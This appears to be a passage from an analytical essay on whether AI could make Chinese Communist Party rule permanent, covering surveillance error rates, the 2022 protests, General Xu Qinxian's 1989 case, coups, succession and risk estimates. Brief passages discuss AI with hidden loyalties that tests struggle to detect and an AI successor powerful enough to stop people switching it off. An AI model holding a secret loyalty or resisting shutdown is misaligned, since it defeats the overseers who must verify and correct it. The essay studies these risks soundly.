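Suppose a surveillance system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It will catch about ten threats, but it will also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000 innocents. Only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. The police can either ignore the alerts or spend their time investigating people who have done nothing.

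The share of flags that are correct depends on the error rate as much as on the rarity of opponents, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". If the system wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of a million innocent people and still catches nearly all the threats, it produces about 100 false alarms, and one flag in eleven is correct. A police force can investigate the roughly 110 people flagged. Across all of China, the same rate would produce about 140,000 false alarms, not many more than the number of officials the party was punishing each year in the 2000s.

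A system could plausibly reach that rate when matching faces to a list of known people, a task that Anastasopoulos and Lian agree AI does well. Predicting who will organise a protest is much harder, and the police can't easily measure their own mistakes. If they detain someone in advance, they never find out what that person would have done. Some people who will join a protest next month haven't decided to yet. People also change their behaviour when they learn what the system flags, so a model trained on last year's dissidents may miss new ones.

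A regime could also use AI to check the alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect alerts to pile up while human analysts work through them, but a language model could cheaply read the messages and travel records of 10,000 flagged people. If it correctly cleared 99 percent of the innocent people, about 100 of them would still be flagged. This works only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first. Two systems trained on the same police files would probably flag many of the same innocent people.

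The regime may not mind the errors much. In the original example, following up every flag is worthwhile if the regime thinks missing one real opponent is about a thousand times as bad as bothering one innocent person. Leaders who remember 1989 might well think so, particularly if the innocent person gets a phone call or loses a train ticket rather than going to prison. In Xinjiang the authorities interned a million people or more, by most outside estimates, without endangering their rule. But errors that fall on the Han majority are more dangerous to the party. Most Han Chinese did not share the risk of internment, and Uyghurs make up less than 1 percent of China's population.

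### The end of zero-Covid

During the pandemic, the errors did affect the majority. A phone app gave people a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they could travel, enter a building or leave home. Some people's codes turned red without a clear explanation or any workable way to appeal. The codes relied more on fixed rules than on predictive AI, but they let officials automatically control almost everyone's movements.

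In 2022 officials in Henan province used that control against protesters. Several rural banks there had frozen their customers' savings after a corruption scandal. When depositors tried to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, their codes turned red. The city's investigators later counted 1,317 such cases and punished five officials. The officials had targeted the depositors deliberately, so this was abuse rather than a statistical error, although Anastasopoulos and Lian present it as part of the calibration problem. Hundreds of depositors still gathered in Zhengzhou that July, and men in plain clothes beat some of them.

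A larger challenge came in the autumn. On 13 October a man hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked the lockdowns and called Xi a dictator. On 24 November a fire in a high-rise in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown measures had contributed to the deaths. Within days thousands were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to ban, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government lifted most of its Covid restrictions. Meanwhile, the police detained or pressured some participants, and several told reporters that officers had traced them through their phones.

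Weber, Anastasopoulos and Lian all treat these events, known as the White Paper protests, as a failure of surveillance. The largest surveillance system in the world did not prevent them, and the government soon dropped the policy the protesters opposed. Of the three parts of Nathan's Tiananmen pattern, only a split in the leadership was missing. Xi had filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies a month earlier, and AI played no role in those appointments.

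The same events can also be seen as successful adaptation. The party removed the main grievance, let the crowds go home and then found people who had taken part. No senior leader lost office, and the party did not send in the army, whereas in 1989 it had needed martial law and a massacre to end the protests. The ability to identify participants afterwards may also discourage the next protest, because the first people to join know that the police can find them.

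The protests may not have caused the change of policy. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading despite the controls, and the lockdowns were draining local budgets. But the party survived the episode, so the second reading fits the outcome better. On that reading, AI played a fairly small part, helping to punish protesters rather than prevent protest. The party could also end this grievance by dropping a policy, but it could not have met a demand for free elections that way.

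### What the leaders can know

If the protests did influence the decision, the leaders learned something from them that their data had not made clear. This is the dictator's information problem. Fear makes citizens and officials hide what they think and know, so the ruler is badly informed.

AI may reduce the part of the party's information problem that officials cause. Weber argues that cameras and automated analysis let Beijing see events directly, so local officials will find it harder to play down a riot or exaggerate a success. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more doubtful, because local officials still produce much of the data and can suppress alerts when Beijing wants stability or inflate them when it wants vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reason to overstate the systems' reliability.

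Even accurate surveillance needs someone to interpret it. In the autumn of 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, about 65 kilometres away. Cameras could show where the students were going, but the authorities could not tell from the footage how many more would join the following weekend. Weber writes that although the authorities could watch the rides for weeks, the numbers still surprised them, and they abruptly banned the rides in November.

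Citizens' opinions are harder to observe. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a study by Eddie Yang, who took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect politically sensitive content. Because people censor themselves, the posts contained too little of the language that might appear in a crisis, and a model trained on them was bad at recognising it. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved the model significantly.

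Today's language models learn from text written all over the world, so Chinese censors may now get some of that benefit without trying. This would help them recognise forbidden opinions, but not learn how many people privately hold them. They might learn more from private conversations with chatbots, at least until users realised that the police were reading them. The lawsuits and petitions that Nathan described were more useful for this because people who wanted their pension or their land back had a reason to say what was wrong, whereas surveillance gives people a reason to keep quiet. AI therefore probably helps the leaders more in getting around dishonest officials than in learning what frightened citizens think, and it could make the citizens more guarded. The party has ruled with poor information since 1949, so the problem isn't fatal in itself, but it makes a crisis more likely to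 take the leaders by surprise.

AI could also help the party's opponents to spread their views. In September 2026 the Ministry of State Security, which Chen Yixin heads, warned that networks using AI could cheaply produce persuasive, human-seeming discourse on an industrial scale. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that the ministry said this could threaten the party's leadership and governing position. The danger is plausible, although a security ministry has an interest in finding threats and the government is still promoting AI throughout the economy and public services. Chinese censorship has depended partly on few people being both able to write persuasively and brave enough to try. With AI, a handful of such people, or a foreign government, could produce as much as thousands of writers, and the censors would need AI of their own to keep up.

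## From long survival to permanent rule: soldiers, succession and outside rivals

A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling in any given year has about a 46 percent chance of lasting 77 years, as the party has, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. The party's record so far therefore fits a modest yearly risk almost as well as no risk at all. For the fourth premise to hold, AI has to bring that risk very close to zero, even when soldiers waver, a leader dies or a foreign rival pulls ahead.

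### The general who balked

Ceaușescu fell in December 1989 because of defection, meaning the refusal of soldiers, police or officials to carry out a regime's orders. The Chinese party had faced a smaller case that May, when Major General Xu Qinxian objected to leading the 38th Group Army into Beijing. A six-hour video of his closed trial appeared online on 25 November 2025, and Human Rights in China published *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) three days later.

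The 38th was an elite force stationed in Hebei, the province around Beijing. Xu was in the capital for treatment of kidney stones. At about four in the afternoon on 18 May, according to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order*, his superiors ordered him to enforce martial law. Xu disagreed, telling them that the protests were a political matter and that the police and the Beijing garrison could handle them. He said good and bad people were mixed in the crowds, so commanders who carried out the order badly would become villains in the history books. He asked for higher bodies to review the decision and said he was unwilling to take part.

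Joseph Torigian's *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026) uses the video to give a less heroic account than the flat refusal many people remember. Xu still passed the order to his army by telephone. The next day his fellow officers talked him into leading the army after all, and he issued instructions on how to prepare. None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to remove him. At the trial Xu denied refusing the order.

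The prosecution also accused Xu of claiming that the army answered to the national legislature rather than the party. He said he had only named the legislature as one of several bodies that might review the decision. Torigian thinks Xu was probably telling the truth, but even mentioning the legislature as one possibility was dangerous, because many people in the party hoped an emergency session would end the crisis peacefully.

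Xu's refusal did not stop the crackdown, because the army could act without him. He said in his own defence that the soldiers served the party and would enforce martial law whether he commanded them or not. On 20 May the 38th set out without him, but crowds of residents kept it out of central Beijing that day. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals, who had no troops to withhold, also appealed for a peaceful solution.

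Defection threatens a regime when many people refuse together, and an officer considering refusal has to guess what the others will do. Kuran described the same problem for protesters. Yang seems to have understood it. News of Xu's objection reached the students at once, and Yang made an example of him before anyone could copy him, even though Xu had already dropped his objection. A military court later sent Xu to prison.

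Xu's case shows that a leadership willing to act quickly can isolate one reluctant general. It doesn't show what would have happened if several commanders had refused, or if Xu had refused on 3 June with his troops already in the streets. Xi has told officers that in 1989 "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy". Torigian doubts that Xi can take such loyalty for granted, because Xi lacks the prestige Deng had as a revolutionary leader and military man.

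### Replacing the people who might refuse

A ruler with an army of machines would not have to worry about another commander refusing orders as Xu did. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Advanced AI could end that dependence. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and other systems could do officials' work. Strikes would lose their force because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could make these systems loyal to him alone and then discard even the allies who had helped him.

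Lian's objection, that the police who have to act on surveillance can shirk or change sides, applies to the technology that regimes have now. It is compatible with Forethought's argument, which is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such technology was far beyond anything then available. AI has improved greatly since then, but a regime also needs robots that can hold a street or drag someone out of a flat, and Weber found that China did not allow its police robots to make arrests.

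Iran's uprising of January 2026 fits Lian's account. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair. But in January millions of people marched in all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

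Cameras meant to enforce a dress code are a poor test of a system like China's, which is built to stop protests before they start. But once the crowds were out, the result depended on whether armed men would shoot, and enough of them did. A regime may not need robots if it can find people willing to kill for it, including foreigners with fewer ties to the crowd.

A ruler can also use AI to watch subordinates without replacing them. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Maria Nagawa argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe them. AI tools can now merge and analyse records once held in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish officials they consider disloyal. Such surveillance weakens Lian's argument even without robots. If software had detected Xu's doubts a week earlier, Yang could have replaced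 him before he received the order.

China tried something similar against corruption with Zero Trust, a system that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. This happened during Xi's anti-corruption campaign, so even a powerful leader could not simply impose the system on the people who had to run it.

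Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier also argue that automation creates a new group the ruler has to trust. They call the engineers who build and maintain the systems "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who installed and removed emperors. During a coup, they could delay an alert by a few hours or make a recognition system fail, and the ruler might not understand the technology well enough to notice. China's best AI models come from private companies such as DeepSeek, not from the party or state agencies.

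A few hundred engineers are easier to watch and reward than an army of two million, and AI may take over much of the engineers' work. Gunitsky himself mentions a prominent researcher who expects AI systems to become fully autonomous soon. But somebody would still have to make sure the systems were loyal. Forethought warns that whoever trains an AI could give it a secret loyalty that tests would struggle to detect, and says its argument applies to autocracies as well as democracies. AI would protect the party from a hesitant general by leaving fewer people able to defect, but each of those people could do more damage. The same technology could help a disloyal general, or the head of an AI company, overthrow the party.

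### Xi's generals and the army's policy on AI

So far Xi has dealt with generals of doubtful loyalty by purging them. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. In September the party leadership decided to expel both men. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes, and that military prosecutors would take over their cases.

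Those are the official charges, and the real reasons remain uncertain. Jaehwan Lim (2026) reports in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that some analysts think the two men had clashed with Xi over how fast the army could modernise. Of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin was left by August. He had made his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field.

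Xi removed his most experienced commanders without any public sign of resistance, which again suggests that isolated generals are easy to remove. The removals are weaker evidence that the army would obey an order to fire on a crowd, because officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong reason to hide any doubts. Xi may not learn of those doubts until he gives the order.

The army's public position is that AI will not replace its commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles that the army's official newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles stating that a human commander keeps the final authority or bears the final responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that increase reflects growing interest in AI, since articles that mention AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of those articles that affirmed human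 command rose only from about 5 to 6 percent. The newspaper's usual argument is that only a human can bear responsibility for war.

This position concerns war more than repression at home, and Xi could change it. Lim suspects Xi already hopes to use AI to make up for the officers he has removed. But software that advises commanders relies partly on reports from their units, and frightened officers have reason to exaggerate how ready those units are. The commission's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, warned against "fabricated training results". Systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as targeting systems, are less exposed to this problem. Human commanders might therefore still mislead Xi about whether an army of robots was ready, even if the robots' sensors detected a crowd accurately.

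### An heir that does not die

Even a perfectly obedient army needs a leader, and Xi is 73. The next party congress is due in autumn 2027, and the Cuban news site 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reports that he is preparing for a fourth term without an heir.

On 24 November 2026 state media announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a possible successor to Xi. He is the fourth member of the 24-man Politburo to come under investigation since 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026). Xi and his premier, Li Qiang, both held the Shanghai post before becoming national leaders. Jianli Yang's *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* (2026) reports that some observers had considered Chen a promising candidate to succeed Xi. Yang, an exiled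 dissident, sees a dilemma common to dictators. They have to arrange the succession, but anyone they choose becomes a threat.

An AI successor appears to solve the succession problem, because a system that worked as intended would have no ambitions of its own. *AGI and Lock-In*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that 80,000 Hours recommends for the technical case, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years. Unlike people, who change their minds and die, a digital system could keep its goals and continue running through the copying and error correction that Clare describes, and by moving to new hardware when the old wears out.

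This works only if the ruler's engineers can give an AI the goals he wants and confirm that it has them. Nobody can do this reliably, even with today's models. Exact copying also preserves the wording of an instruction better than its meaning. An order to protect the party's leadership doesn't settle how much freedom to allow private business, or whether to end a lockdown when people protest against it. The regime could consult a saved copy of the original AI, but that copy would have no information about the circumstances that raised the question.

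The AI would also need enough power to stop people from switching it off. *AGI and Lock-In* reaches its most confident conclusion about an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create and equip to defend itself. One country's government, with strong rivals abroad, would be in a much weaker position.

The politics look harder still. If the AI controls the army while the ruler is alive, he has created a subordinate more powerful than any general, and must trust both the system and its engineers. If he withholds that control until he dies, his surviving colleagues have to hand it to the AI, and they may prefer to rule themselves. The party has a poor record of respecting dead leaders' wishes. Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his colleagues arrested his widow and three of her allies. A little over two years later, Deng began to dismantle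 Mao's economic system.

Deng's reversal raises a problem for the whole argument. The second premise is that the party survived because it could change course, but an AI faithful to Mao's programme would have prevented the party's most important change. An AI could instead hold only the party's rule fixed and change everything else as needed, but the ruler would have to let it overturn his own policies after his death. Xi, who blames the Soviet collapse partly on the repudiation of Lenin and Stalin, seems unlikely to agree to that.

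Regimes can often survive a succession without AI. The Chinese party survived Mao's death with no settled procedure for replacing him, and North Korea's ruling family has twice passed power from father to son. But a regime that lasts for centuries has to get through dozens of successions, and even a small risk at each one adds up. An AI that removed that risk would do more to prolong the regime's rule than any improvement in surveillance cameras.

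### Foreign rivals and the odds

The party's survival is poor evidence about whether a totalitarian state could dominate the world. The party outlasted a domestic crisis without defeating any foreign power. It has nuclear weapons, which make an invasion unlikely, and it has not fought a major war since it attacked Vietnam in 1979. Foreign governments also did little to bring it down after the killings in Beijing. American and European bans on arms sales are still in force, but most other sanctions ended within a few years, and foreign investment helped pay for the boom that followed.

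This record best fits the scenario that 80,000 Hours calls "one country is lost", in which a regime becomes entrenched in one large state. The organisation thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such a regime would still have to coexist indefinitely with other states, including some with better AI. It might also depend on them for technology, since many autocracies, unlike China, cannot build their own models. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Gunitsky notes that the company shut both off for every customer until the government lifted the controls.

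80,000 Hours estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. It gives a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds:

*25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%*

That is about one chance in 320. The organisation says it is very uncertain about all three inputs.

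The party's survival bears mainly on the last of them, the chance of success. It can't tell us whether future AI will make permanent rule possible. The party's determination to stay in power has some bearing on whether anyone would try, but wanting to keep power is common among rulers, and a totalitarian lock-in is a much more extreme aim. If the precedent persuaded someone to raise the chance of success from 5 to 20 percent, the result would be four times as high:

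*25% × 25% × 20% = 1.25%*

The 20 percent is only an illustration, and the evidence from China hardly justifies such a large increase. The party has shown that an authoritarian regime can survive one severe crisis and several decades of change, but the estimate defines success as permanent totalitarian rule. It also requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which the party has never gained. 80,000 Hours chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

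A separate estimate for permanent authoritarian rule in one country could reasonably use a higher chance of success, because the regime would not need to dominate other countries, and the weak foreign response after 1989 suggests that rivals might leave it alone. But this outcome would be less bad for humanity as a whole, since most people would live elsewhere.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. A risk of 0.3 percent per century would add up to about 3 percent over ten centuries, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Caplan lowers his figure to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He relies heavily on competition between states to prevent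 a totalitarian world government. His estimates don't cover the chance that one large country could stay under totalitarian rule while the others remained free.
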